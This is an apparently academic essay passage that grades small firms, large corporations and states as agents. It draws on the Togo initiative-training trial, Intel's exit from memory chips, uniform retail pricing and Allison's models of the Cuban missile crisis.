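*Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,500 small businesses in Lomé, the capital of Togo. The owners had applied to a government project financed by the World Bank. Their businesses were at least a year old, had fewer than 50 employees and operated outside agriculture. About half were in commerce, and the rest were in manufacturing or services. The median business made $84 a month in profit. Only 37 per cent kept account books, and fewer than 5 per cent had a written budget.

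The researchers grouped the businesses in threes, matching them by the owner's gender, sector and profits. They randomly assigned one business from each three to ordinary business training, one to "personal initiative" training and one to no training, which put 500 businesses in each condition.

The ordinary course was Business Edge, an international programme that covers accounting, marketing, managing staff and formalising a business. The other course taught hardly any of this and focused on personal initiative, which psychologists define as a mindset that is self-starting, looks ahead and persists when things go wrong. Owners practised setting goals, planning, seeking feedback, spotting opportunities and getting round obstacles. In the World Bank's *Personal initiative training continues to yield positive benefits after 7 years*, David McKenzie, one of the economists on the trial, describes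 an exercise in which owners went through their day step by step, asking at each step what they could have done to stop tomorrow from looking exactly the same. In another, they thought of ways to fund a project without a bank loan, such as asking customers to pay in advance.

The two courses differed mainly in content. Each had 36 hours of classes over four weeks in April 2014, then a three-hour visit from a trainer every month for four months. Attendance was about 84 per cent for both. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two and a half years and averaged the results.

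| Compared with no training | Ordinary training | Personal initiative training |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profits | up 11%, not statistically significant | up 30% |
| Monthly sales | up 6%, not statistically significant | up 17%, significant only at the 10% level |
| Share of good business practices in use | up 6 percentage points | up by almost as much |
| Innovation index | up 0.12 standard deviations | up 0.31 standard deviations |
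| Survival of the business | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The 11 per cent gain from ordinary training may well be a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) pooled many trials and found that training raises profits and sales by 5 to 10 per cent on average. Ordinary training in Togo therefore did about as well as expected, and the initiative training did far better.

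Innovation helps explain why. Owners who took the initiative course introduced more new products, and these were more often their own idea and new to the neighbourhood. They were also more likely to move into a different product line, and they borrowed more. They adopted nearly as many standard business practices as owners who were taught those practices in the ordinary course, although the ordinary course improved record-keeping more.

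### Initiative as a part of agency

The three parts of personal initiative resemble criteria for agency. Self-starting is part of autonomy, looking ahead lengthens the planning horizon, and persistence is the goal persistence that Boddy and Joseph grade in AI systems. The course also encouraged adaptability by urging owners to change how they worked. The trial is unusually useful here because it increased several components of agency in some firms while similar firms received no training.

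Before the training, owners scored between 2.1 and 5.0 on a five-point scale of personal initiative, with an average of 4.2, so firms of the same kind in the same city differed in initiative, at least by their owners' accounts. Both courses raised the score, and the initiative course raised it by almost twice as much as the other. Size and trade don't fix a small firm's agency, and a few weeks of classes can change it.

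The control group also accounts for luck. The untrained firms went through the same boom or slump as the trained ones, so the extra profits must have come from the training.

It's less clear what the training changed in the owners. It may have made them better at pursuing what they already wanted, or made them want profit more. Either change would raise profits, but only the first would strictly be a gain in goal-directedness. The initiative scores can't show which happened, because owners who have spent 36 hours hearing about initiative know which answers sound good. New products are better evidence because introducing one takes action as well as good answers.

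The researchers taught only the owner of each firm and provided no money, equipment or new staff, so any change began with the owner. Within months the firms were selling different things. One would expect this if the owner is the agent and the business is largely how the owner acts.

### Did the gains last?

In 2021, about seven years after the training, Campos, Frese and colleagues interviewed 83 per cent of the owners again (*Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success*, 2025). Those who had taken the initiative course were making $91 a month more than the control group, a gain of 52 per cent. Measured the same way, the gain over the first two years was $64 a month. Ordinary training still had no significant effect. The untrained businesses that survived were making about the same as before, $202 a month in 2013 and $196 in 2021.

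The average combines results for men and women that diverged over time, which surprised the researchers. Men and women had gained almost the same amount after two years, but by seven years men's gain had grown to $148 a month, while women's had fallen to $39, a gain that could be due to chance. The men had also built up much more equipment and other capital.

The women's initiative scores, though, were still up by almost as much as the men's, 0.09 points against 0.11. Campos and colleagues suggest that women may work in trades, such as selling food or clothing, where demand is too low for a business to keep growing. Women may also have spent the money on their families, but the survey didn't ask about household spending, and indirect checks gave little support for this explanation. If weak demand is the reason, these owners had more initiative but little opportunity to use it, which is a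 mild version of the paralysed planner's problem.

*The Impact of Soft-Skills Training for Entrepreneurs in Jamaica* (Ubfal, Arraiz and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar trial with 945 owners, most of whom had no employees. One group took a 40-hour course on initiative and perseverance, another took a course split equally between initiative and ordinary business training, and a third group had no training. After three months, a combined index of sales and profits had risen by 0.28 standard deviations in the first group, mainly among men, but the gain had disappeared after twelve months. The mixed course had no significant effect at either point.

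The Jamaican owners did become more persistent, but this didn't make most of them richer. A year after the course, they still did better than the control group in a game, played for real rewards, that tested whether people keep trying after a setback. Results in such a game are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

Results from other trials are also inconsistent. *Soft Skills Training for Entrepreneurship and Workforce Development* (2025), a review by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that a three-day course raised sales in a small Ugandan trial. In Ethiopia, a trial with 2,000 women found no effect on business performance, but a different mindset course there raised profits by 30 per cent among 800 women. Results seemed better when the trainers had run businesses themselves.

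Ubfal and colleagues think the monthly visits may explain why the training worked so well in Togo, because Jamaican owners had no one to help them apply the course once it ended. That's plausible, but the ordinary course in Togo came with the same visits and achieved much less, so the visits can't be the only reason. Jamaica is also richer than Togo, and many Jamaican owners dropped out of the surveys. The evidence so far suggests that training can raise an owner's initiative, sometimes for years, but that whether the firm then achieves more depends on its market, its capital and perhaps follow-up visits.

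### Staying small on purpose

All of these trials measure firms' success mainly by profits and sales. That makes sense for owners who signed up for business training, but many owners elsewhere have other goals.

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, used a US survey of 1,214 people who were starting a business. Respondents could give up to two reasons for starting one. Just over half gave a reason other than money, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. About 41 per cent had a business idea or a new product in mind, and only 34 per cent mentioned income. About three-quarters wanted a business they could run themselves or with a few key employees, rather than one as large as possible. The median founder expected four employees after five years. Only 15 per cent expected to develop any technology or process of their own.

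This fits the trades that small businesses are in. Plumbers, dentists, lawyers, estate agents and small shopkeepers mostly provide a familiar service to local customers. Because such a firm's productivity depends directly on its owner's skills, as Hurst and Pugsley point out, a dentist can't double the practice by buying a second chair.

These firms do badly when measured against the profit-maximising firm of economists' models. Suppose a plumber turns down a contract that would double the firm's profits, because it would mean hiring four people and spending every week supervising them. A measure like MEG would give the plumber a poor score for this decision if the goal is to maximise profit, but a good score if the goal is to earn a decent living without managing anyone.

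A firm that doesn't maximise profit may be just as goal-directed as one that does. But if we can choose the goal after seeing what the firm does, even an idle firm counts as successfully pursuing idleness, just as Dennett's lectern counts as successfully staying where it is.

Hurst and Pugsley's survey partly avoids this, because founders reported their motives at the outset. Founders with non-financial motives were more likely than founders with a new idea to enter a crowded market, and less likely to want to grow. Most of these findings concern what founders wanted and expected, not what they later did. After four years, the two kinds of firm were the same size, because nearly all the survivors had at most one employee. An outside observer couldn't tell a founder who wanted to stay small from one who wanted to grow and failed.

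The income that owners give up is better evidence of what they want. Hurst and Pugsley cite earlier research finding that the median small business owner earns less over time than they would as an employee. Counting unreported income narrows the gap but doesn't seem to close it. People who accept lower earnings year after year to stay independent probably do want independence. Inconsistency would count against goal-directedness, for example if an owner wants both rapid growth and free evenings and keeps abandoning one for the other.

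The American results can't be applied directly to Lomé, because fewer than 4 per cent of the US founders said they were starting a business for lack of other work, a common reason in poorer countries. Profits in the Togo control group stayed flat for eight years, which might be because owners were content, lacked customers or lacked initiative. The results of the initiative course suggest that at least some owners lacked initiative.

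### Two weeks of cash

A firm can pursue its owner's goals only while it can pay its bills. Bartik, Bertrand and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of COVID-19 on small business outcomes and expectations*, surveyed more than 5,800 small US businesses between 28 March and 4 April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic. Of these businesses, 43 per cent had temporarily closed, and the whole group had cut its total staff by 39 per cent since January.

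The median firm with monthly expenses above $10,000 had enough cash for about two weeks, while firms with lower expenses had enough for about a month. Seventy-two per cent of firms expected to be open in December if the crisis lasted one month, but only 47 per cent did if it lasted four months. About 46 per cent of firms with fewer than five employees had closed, compared with 26 per cent of those with 100 to 499.

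The survey probably overstates the closures, because it reached only members of an online business network who chose to answer. The researchers later phoned 200 businesses that had answered and 200 active members that hadn't. Of those that had answered, 42 per cent said they were open, compared with 56 per cent of those that hadn't. Many firms were closed even in the second group.

Thin reserves limit efficacy, because a firm with two weeks of cash can't buy out a rival or wait for a better offer from its landlord. They also shorten the planning horizon. An owner may have a ten-year plan but can't take on a project that loses money for six months before it pays off, unless somebody else funds it.

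Outside funding can reduce an owner's autonomy. More than 70 per cent of owners expected to take emergency aid when the survey described a scheme like the one Congress had just passed. The government would forgive a loan in full only if the firm spent most of the money on payroll and kept or quickly rehired its workers. This gave a restaurant owner who would rather have used the time to refit the kitchen a reason to spend the money on wages instead.

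Small firms with little cash can still last for years. The businesses in Togo were typically about ten years old when the trial began, and 88 per cent of those whose owners received no training were still operating seven years later, after a pandemic. They survived by doing roughly the same thing each month, which takes persistence but not much planning.

### The small firm's profile

These grades are for a typical owner-run firm, with the owner counted as part of it, which matters most for autonomy.

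| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Medium | One person can settle the firm's goals, but the goals are often not profit, and initiative in pursuing them varies widely |
| Autonomy | High | No boss or parent company has to approve anything, although lenders and aid schemes may impose conditions in a crisis |
| Adaptability | Medium | The owner can change course in a day, but most firms rarely introduce anything new |
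| Efficacy | Low | Few workers, little capital and almost no influence beyond local customers |
| Planning horizon | Short | Cash for a few weeks or months, and no reliable way to continue a plan without the owner |
| Generality | Low | Usually one trade, although some owners add product lines or second businesses |

The generality grade is based on what the business does, so it doesn't count the owner's ability to cook, argue about politics or raise children. A plumbing firm doesn't become more general because its owner speaks four languages.

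## A large corporation: Intel's exit from memory chips

A plumbing firm with two workers is hard to separate from the plumber, but Intel had 15,900 employees in 1980, and no one person could have known what they were all doing. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce had founded the company in 1968, and it grew rich on DRAM (dynamic random access memory), chips that hold a computer's working data. In the mid-1980s it gave up DRAM to focus on microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations.

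Robert Burgelman, a Stanford strategy scholar who studied Intel from the inside for twelve years, described its exit from DRAM memory chips in a 1994 paper, *Fading Memories*. The case is useful for judging how much agency a corporation has because Intel had largely left the DRAM business before its leaders decided to leave it.

### From 83 per cent of the market to about 1

In the 1970s Intel made its money by selling complex chips at high prices while nobody else could make them, according to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019). Once rivals had copied a chip and cut its price, Intel dropped it and moved on to the next generation. Sales grew from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980, even though typically only 10 to 20 per cent of the chips worked and the machines stood idle four-fifths of the time.

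Intel could sustain that while it had no serious competition. But by the end of the 1970s about a dozen firms were making memory chips, and the Japanese firms were making better chips at lower cost, according to the business site Commoncog. Intel, which had created the DRAM market, became a minor supplier in it. The investor newsletter findvalue23, in *History*, puts Intel's share at 83 per cent in 1974 and 1.3 per cent in 1984. Other sources give a slightly higher low point, with 2 to 3 per cent in an article from Stanford's business school, Stanford GSB (1996), and 4 to 5 per cent in a post on the website of Cadence, which makes chip-design software.

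Some people at Intel knew a large part of the reason. The American manager of its Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese production lines wasted far fewer chips than Intel's. Eugene Flath, who ran component production, recalled, "Nobody believed him, including me." When Intel's engineers began touring Japanese plants in autumn 1983, they found lines on which about 90 per cent of the chips worked. Intel had doubled its own average by mid-1984, but only to 50 per cent.

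### How a factory rule shrank the memory business

Intel made its chips on silicon wafers, and its factories could process only a limited number each month. According to Burgelman, the rule for allocating them was to favour the products with the largest profit margin per wafer.

For example, suppose a wafer of DRAMs yields 100 working chips that each earn $1 above their cost, and a wafer of microprocessors yields 40 that each earn $20. The first wafer earns $100 and the second $800, so the planners give the next free wafer to microprocessors. They do this until they have met the demand for microprocessors, and DRAMs get the remaining capacity. Chip-makers also waste fewer chips as they gain experience making them, so a product that loses volume tends to fall behind on cost. That lowers its margin, and it gets even fewer wafers at the next allocation.

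Nobody who applies this rule needs an opinion on whether Intel should be in the memory business.

The rule matters most when capacity is scarce, as it was when demand surged in 1983. Flath and Willard Kauffman, who ran the chip factories, reserved Intel's capacity for its most advanced and profitable chips and looked for Japanese firms to make the oldest ones. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, wrote in the memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that only one of Intel's eight chip factories was still making memory by the time top management decided to leave the memory business. DRAMs brought in 5 per cent of sales in 1984, and Intel consistently lost money on them.

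Its engineers had nevertheless developed a new one-megabit DRAM. In November 1984 Grove and Moore, who was chief executive, decided not to manufacture it. In mid-1985, as FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* retells the story, Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove asked why they shouldn't walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves. Late that year, Intel announced that it would stop supplying DRAMs.

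By then, DRAMs were too small a part of Intel's business to explain the crisis that followed. Intel lost $173 million in 1986, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Lécuyer attributes the losses mainly to EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, which had been Intel's most profitable product until then. Japanese firms had cut EPROM prices by 90 per cent in nine months, and Intel had to match them.

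### Who decided?

| When | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| From 1983 | Factory capacity went to the most profitable chips | Production heads and the planners below them |
| November 1984 | Intel shelved its one-megabit DRAM | Moore and Grove |
| Mid-1985 | The conversation about a new chief executive | Moore and Grove |
| Late 1985 | Intel announced its exit from DRAMs | Moore and Grove |

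Burgelman argues that middle managers made the decision. By giving capacity to microprocessors in 1983 and 1984, they had in effect left the DRAM market, and Moore and Grove endorsed this later. Lécuyer gives top management a larger role, since Flath and Kauffman had Moore and Grove's support for the 1983 policy of favouring profitable chips. Both accounts could be right, because Moore and Grove could have supported the policy without seeing that it would end Intel's DRAM business. According to Stanford GSB, many of Intel's top managers still thought of it as a DRAM company when its share of that market was 2 or 3 per cent.

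Even Burgelman's teaching cases don't give a single date for the decision. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005) describes top management as still facing the choice at the end of 1984, while *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991) refers to a decision made in 1985.

Peter French, whose view of corporate acts Velasquez opposed, proposed a test that could apply to Intel's exit. He argued in 1979 that a corporation has an "internal decision structure" with two parts. One is its lines of authority, which set who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the board vote on any purchase above a certain size. Others concern policy, and under these an act counts as done for the company's reasons if it carries out an established policy.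 French holds that when people act within this structure, their separate acts make up a corporate act with a corporate intention.

Each allocation of wafers at Intel passes this test, because the people who made it had the authority to do so and were carrying out a policy. So Intel intentionally made more microprocessors and fewer DRAMs in, say, March 1984. But it doesn't follow that Intel was intentionally leaving the memory business that month. No planner had the authority to close a product line, and Intel's official strategy still included DRAMs. On French's account, Intel left intentionally only when Moore and Grove, who had that authority, chose to.

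Intel had little memory business left by the time it decided to leave, and something similar happens to people. A freelance musician who takes the best-paid job on offer every week may notice after two years that all of the work is now teaching. The musician chose each job but didn't choose to give up performing until they noticed the change and decided not to go back. We would still consider the musician an agent.

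Critics of French object that companies often don't make decisions through their official structure. At Intel the official structure seems to have worked, but the company's commitment to giving wafer capacity to the products with the highest margins conflicted with its commitment to being a memory company. A board that decides by majority vote can end up contradicting itself in a similar way. The people who allocated wafers had no reason to raise the conflict, and those attached to the memory business were slow to see it.

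### One agent adapting, or managers explaining a drift?

The exit can be read as the act of a single agent that noticed a business was failing and moved its resources to a better one. It can also be read as a drift that nobody intended and that managers later described as a strategy.

In *Strategy Is Destiny*, Burgelman calls a company a "rational actor" when a leader decides and everybody carries out the decision. He calls it an "internal ecology" when people at many levels start initiatives that compete for money and capacity, and the company's rules for allocating money and capacity select the winners. Burgelman thinks Intel resembled an internal ecology in its memory years. It later resembled a rational actor, when Grove was chief executive, which Burgelman considers a rare achievement for any company.

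An ecology isn't normally an agent. A forest may become more resistant to drought as the trees that need more water die, but it doesn't plan for drought. If Intel changed only in this way, the second reading is correct. But Intel's managers chose their allocation rule to make the company money and could have replaced it, whereas nobody chose the conditions that select the trees. Intel was therefore pursuing a goal during the drift, although the goal was profit and not an exit from DRAMs.

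It was pursuing that goal rather blindly, since a rule that compares today's margins would also deny resources to a promising new product that needed five years to become profitable. The rule worked well here because the business with the better future was already the more profitable one. Rumelt notes that Intel's profitable, growing microprocessor business made the exit easier.

The exit is also weak evidence of purpose because most American chip-makers left the DRAM market in 1985. Many ways of running a chip company would have led to the same decision, as with the widened target in MacDermott and colleagues' grid world.

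Intel's next steps are much better evidence of agency. Until then, chip-makers had licensed at least one other firm to make each of their products, because customers didn't want to depend on a single supplier. Moore and Grove refused to do this for Intel's new microprocessor, the 386, so that they could control its price. Customers would accept this only if Intel's own factories were reliable. Moore and Grove put Craig Barrett in charge of the factories and told him to halve manufacturing costs in 1985 and again in 1986. Barrett closed eight plants, laid off nearly 5,000 operators and brought in Japanese production methods. Intel also sued the Japanese firm NEC for copying the internal code of its microprocessors. These steps supported one another, and it is hard to see how Intel could have drifted into them. By 1992 Intel was the largest chip-maker in the world.

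Grove's question to Moore also supports the first reading. Moore took it for granted that an outsider running Intel would leave the memory business. If he was right, the choice depended on the company's position and its goal of making money, and hardly at all on who was in charge. The story also suggests that Grove and Moore had delayed the exit.

The most plausible account is that Intel adapted without a plan until late 1984 and with one from 1985. In the earlier period, apparently none of the managers intended the overall result, which is awkward for Velasquez, who would say that only they had real intentions. But a defender of group agency can't easily say that Intel intended it either.

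### Supermarkets that leave money on the table

By following its allocation rule, Intel at least kept comparing its products. Large firms with no routine for making such comparisons may miss profitable options for years.

In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) found an example in checkout data that the research company Nielsen collected from 2006 to 2014 at 22,680 shops in 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and general merchandise stores. For the main analysis, they compared the prices of 1,365 products, such as a twelve-can pack of Coca-Cola, in 9,415 food stores.

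Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in every shop, although a few set different prices for different regions. This is surprising because their customers' incomes differ. In the average chain, local income per person was $23,100 at a shop near the bottom of the range and $41,600 at one near the top. Shoppers in richer areas are generally less sensitive to price, so a profit-maximising chain would charge them more.

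To estimate how much more, DellaVigna and Gentzkow measured how sales in each shop responded to price changes. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by *e* per cent, and each unit costs the chain *c*, their model gives the most profitable price as:

price = *c* × *e* / (*e* − 1)

In a typical chain, *e* was 2.22 at one of the least price-sensitive shops and 2.81 at one of the most sensitive. For a product that costs the chain $1, the best prices are therefore about $1.82 and $1.55, a difference of 17 per cent. Actual prices at such shops differed by 0.4 per cent.

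By this model, the median food chain forgoes $16.1 million in profit a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue. That is a lot for an industry whose operating profit is about 3 per cent of revenue, according to an estimate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite.

The study also covered 114 shops that changed hands in eight mergers. The customers stayed much the same, but each shop's prices switched from matching the old chain's to matching the new chain's. To predict the price of orange juice in one of these shops, it helps more to know who owns it than who shops there. This makes the chains look more like single agents, but not like profit-maximising ones.

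After talking to managers and consultants, DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that managerial inertia is the main explanation for uniform pricing. The teams that would have to do the extra work would get little of the benefit, and a manager who tries something new may take most of the blame if it fails. One former executive at a large retailer agreed that uniform pricing was probably a missed opportunity, but said there were many others and this might be one of the smaller ones.

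Managers also often mentioned their brand's image. The British supermarket Asda told the UK's Competition Commission that abandoning its national pricing would be "commercial suicide". This concern is less convincing for shops that are far apart, because few people know the prices at both. Starbucks, McDonald's and supermarkets that sell petrol all vary their prices by location without much public anger.

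Uniform pricing could also be deliberate and profitable. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* reports research finding that large chains in competitive markets can earn more from national prices, because local pricing would intensify competition. If so, the $16.1 million estimate is too high, since it ignores how rivals would react. DellaVigna and Gentzkow can't rule this out, but they found that chains with more competitors nearby didn't price more uniformly than others, which is some evidence against this explanation. Chains with more to gain from varying their prices did vary them more, as one would expect if changing the system takes a fixed amount of effort.

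On this point, an owner-run shop may do better than a chain with thousands of employees. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite research finding that independent shops in Philadelphia passed a soda tax on to customers more fully than chain stores did.

### Corporations as artificial agents

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks that people who worry about a future shared with artificial agents overlook that corporations already are such agents. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argues that corporations meet the definition of an agent in a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They define an agent as anything we can describe as sensing its surroundings and acting on them.

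This alone doesn't prove much, since a thermostat meets it too. Kuipers adds that a corporation has goals, plans how to achieve them and uses its resources to carry out those plans. It stores some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through set business processes, and partly by having the relevant people check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts on it.

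Kuipers also holds that corporate agency comes in degrees. A tiny corporation's agency is effectively the same as that of its creators, which fits the hairdresser and the plumber, while a large corporation is a separate agent from even its most powerful members. Kuipers's evidence is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent.

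This shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but it may only mean that Apple's other leaders had more power than he did. Kuipers replies that a company decides through politics among its senior managers, just as a brain decides through competing signals between neurons. But Apple's managers, unlike neurons, had their own opinions about Jobs. Intel's drift is better evidence for Kuipers, because the company moved away from memory while many of its most powerful members still believed in it.

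### Who can overrule a corporation?

To grade a corporation's autonomy, we have to decide who belongs to it. If the board, managers and employees do, a board that dismisses a chief executive limits that person's autonomy, not the company's. Shareholders, lenders and regulators are outside the company.

Shareholders elect the board, and they can sell the company to a bidder whom the board dislikes. Courts also protect their interests. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that directors may choose how to make a profit for shareholders but may not replace that goal with another. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had tried to protect its culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

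In practice the rule is looser. Courts presume that a board is acting in the company's best interests unless somebody shows otherwise. As Kuipers points out, directors may spend money on employees, the local community or the climate if they can justify it as good for shareholders in the long term. But once a sale of the company is inevitable, they must get the highest price. A stallholder in Lomé can choose to earn less and go home early without anyone's permission, while the directors of a listed company would have to present the same choice as an investment in long-term value.

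Lenders usually attach conditions to their loans, such as a limit on further borrowing. If a company breaks a condition, the lender can often demand early repayment. These conditions may hardly affect a profitable firm with plenty of cash, but a firm that is losing money may need its bank's consent to carry out a rescue plan.

Regulators can veto some decisions. US competition authorities may block a merger between two supermarket chains, or allow it only if the chains sell shops in the towns where they compete.

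A large corporation can also use government against its rivals in ways a plumber cannot. In October 1985 Intel and several other firms petitioned the US government to act against Japanese companies for selling EPROMs below cost. Facing imminent anti-dumping duties, Japan signed a trade agreement in July 1986 that set minimum prices for its chips and opened 20 per cent of its market to American ones.

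### The large corporation's profile

These grades are for a large listed corporation, and rest mainly on Intel and the retail chains.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Budgets, allocation rules and the law all push towards profit, though firms can overlook large gains for years |
| Autonomy | Medium to high | Managers choose products, prices and investments themselves, but outsiders limit the company's ends and can veto some of its acts |
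| Adaptability | Medium | Intel replaced its main business and rebuilt its factories, but only years after the first warnings, and most retail chains kept uniform prices |
| Efficacy | High | Thousands of staff, large factories, and enough influence to affect a trade agreement |
| Planning horizon | Long | New chips and factories take years to pay off, and projects can outlast the managers who started them |
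| Generality | Medium | Intel could design, manufacture, sue and lobby, but nearly always in order to sell chips |

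## A state: the United States in the Cuban missile crisis

Nearly everything Intel did helped it sell chips, but a government's courts, tax offices and warships serve no single purpose. In October 1962 the United States government came closer than usual to having a single purpose, which was to get Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba.

As with the firms, the grades depend on who counts as part of the agent. Here the state includes the president, Congress, the civilian departments and the armed forces, but not voters, companies or other governments.

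### Thirteen days

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in western Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had privately assured President John F. Kennedy that he would do nothing to worsen Kennedy's political troubles over Cuba. Kennedy saw the evidence on the morning of 16 October and called together about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom, who spent the week secretly comparing possible responses.

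On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop further weapons from reaching Cuba, and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already there. The blockade began on 24 October, and the ships carrying missiles did not try to cross it. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. That same day a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

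### One chess player or several

The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares foreign policy to a chess game in which the audience sees only the moves, on a screen. Most people would assume that one player was choosing the moves to win. But after several games they might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations, each following its own routine, was moving the pieces, or that a committee whose members had different aims was bargaining over every move.

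Allison turns these three suspicions into three models of government.

| Model | Who or what acts | How it explains an action |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The nation, as a single chooser | Find the goal that made the action a sensible choice |
| Organisational process | Large organisations with set procedures | Find the routines that already existed and produced it |
| Bureaucratic politics | Officials with different aims and unequal power | Find out who wanted what, and how they bargained |

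The rational-actor model applies the intentional stance to a country. Allison thinks most experts and newspaper readers use it without noticing, and that it obscures the fact that a government is a conglomerate of organisations and politicians.

### Why a blockade?

On the rational-actor account, the United States considered six responses and chose the best. Doing nothing would have made its other commitments look worthless. Diplomacy would have given the Soviet crews time to finish the sites, and approaching Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion or an air strike would have killed Russians and risked provoking an attack on Berlin. A blockade was firm without being violent, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a naval clash near the United States, where the US Navy was much stronger.

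This explains why the government wanted the missiles out and why it left Khrushchev room to retreat. But it makes the blockade look inevitable, even though most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred an air strike.

The organisational model offers one explanation for why they changed course. Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. When asked for details, the Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and produced a target list that included airfields, storage depots and the guns facing the American base at Guantánamo. The attack would take at least 500 flights. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so the planners assumed they would have to bomb widely to hit them all. On 21 October Kennedy asked once more about a surgical strike, and an Air Force general told him he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness.

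In the second week somebody checked how mobile the missiles were and found that moving one took six days. The planners then worked out a limited strike and added it to the options. Allison concludes that bad information had ruled it out earlier. That seems right, but better information might not have changed the outcome. A single surviving missile could have destroyed an American city, so a cautious president might have refused a strike with much better odds than 90 per cent.

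The bargaining model begins with what each official had at stake. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, first argued that it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. This may have been strategically sound, but it didn't help Kennedy, who had publicly promised in September to act if offensive missiles appeared. The Republicans had also announced that Cuba would be the dominant issue in November's congressional elections.

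McNamara soon saw that Kennedy had to do something forceful, and fell back on the blockade. While the president was away campaigning in Connecticut, his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and adviser, joined McNamara in supporting it. The president trusted these three most. The military chiefs and the CIA's director, John McCone, opposed them. Robert Kennedy said later that if any one of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up.

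If so, the choice depended heavily on who held office. A different president in 1962, with the same photographs and armed forces, might have bombed Cuba, whereas Moore thought any new chief executive of Intel would leave the memory business. For that one decision, the United States looks less like an agent distinct from its members than Intel does, and a little more like the plumber's firm.

### Sites in plain view and a flight nobody cancelled

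The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage and in a layout that American analysts knew from photographs of Soviet territory. It's hard to think of a goal that would explain both. The organisational model easily explains them as the work of different groups. One group ran the shipping and had orders to hide it. Another built the missile sites as it always had at home, where camouflage wasn't part of the job. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that there may also have been sound engineering reasons for the layout, but still count the organisational explanation among the model's interesting suggestions.

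American organisations were no better coordinated. On 4 October the officials who oversaw spy flights decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but it did not fly until ten days later. The CIA and the Air Force spent much of that time disputing whose pilot should fly it, and settled on Air Force pilots in CIA planes. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if the flight's photographs had come a week later.

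Bargaining better explains why nobody had looked in the west of Cuba in September. McCone suspected by August that missiles were coming, and repeatedly sent telegrams saying so from his honeymoon on the Riviera. His deputy was reluctant to circulate them because he knew Kennedy had received the idea coldly. On 9 September a U-2 went down over China. Losing another over Cuba would have embarrassed Kennedy, who was denying that there was anything to find there, so the planners kept flights away from the west of the island.

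The U-2 that strayed off course on 27 October was collecting air samples for a routine programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, which had carried on through the crisis. No one in Washington had argued about the flight, so it was not a result of bargaining. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, had left Alaska for the North Pole area, but the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and he ended up over the far east of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters, carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert, took off to bring him home.

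Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Anyone in Moscow who assumed that the United States was one rational chooser would have looked for the purpose of the flight, and the obvious one was a last reconnaissance before an attack. So the intentional stance can lead people to a convincing but wrong explanation of a state's behaviour.

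### A rational state can be caught out too

Bendor and Hammond agree that governments contain many organisations and officials with their own goals, but object that Allison tested a weak version of the rational actor model. In that version, the state seems to pursue one goal at a time, ignores uncertainty and the distant future, and, above all, faces no opponent who is also thinking. They also find it hard to tell what Allison's other two models assume, or how they differ from each other.

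In one of their examples, the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles there or not. The United States values the outcomes as follows.

| | Missiles installed | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

Close inspection costs money and risks planes, so it's a waste if there are no missiles to find. The Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if inspection is casual. Neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the United States always inspected closely, the Soviet Union would never install missiles. The United States would then relax its inspections, and installing missiles would become worthwhile.

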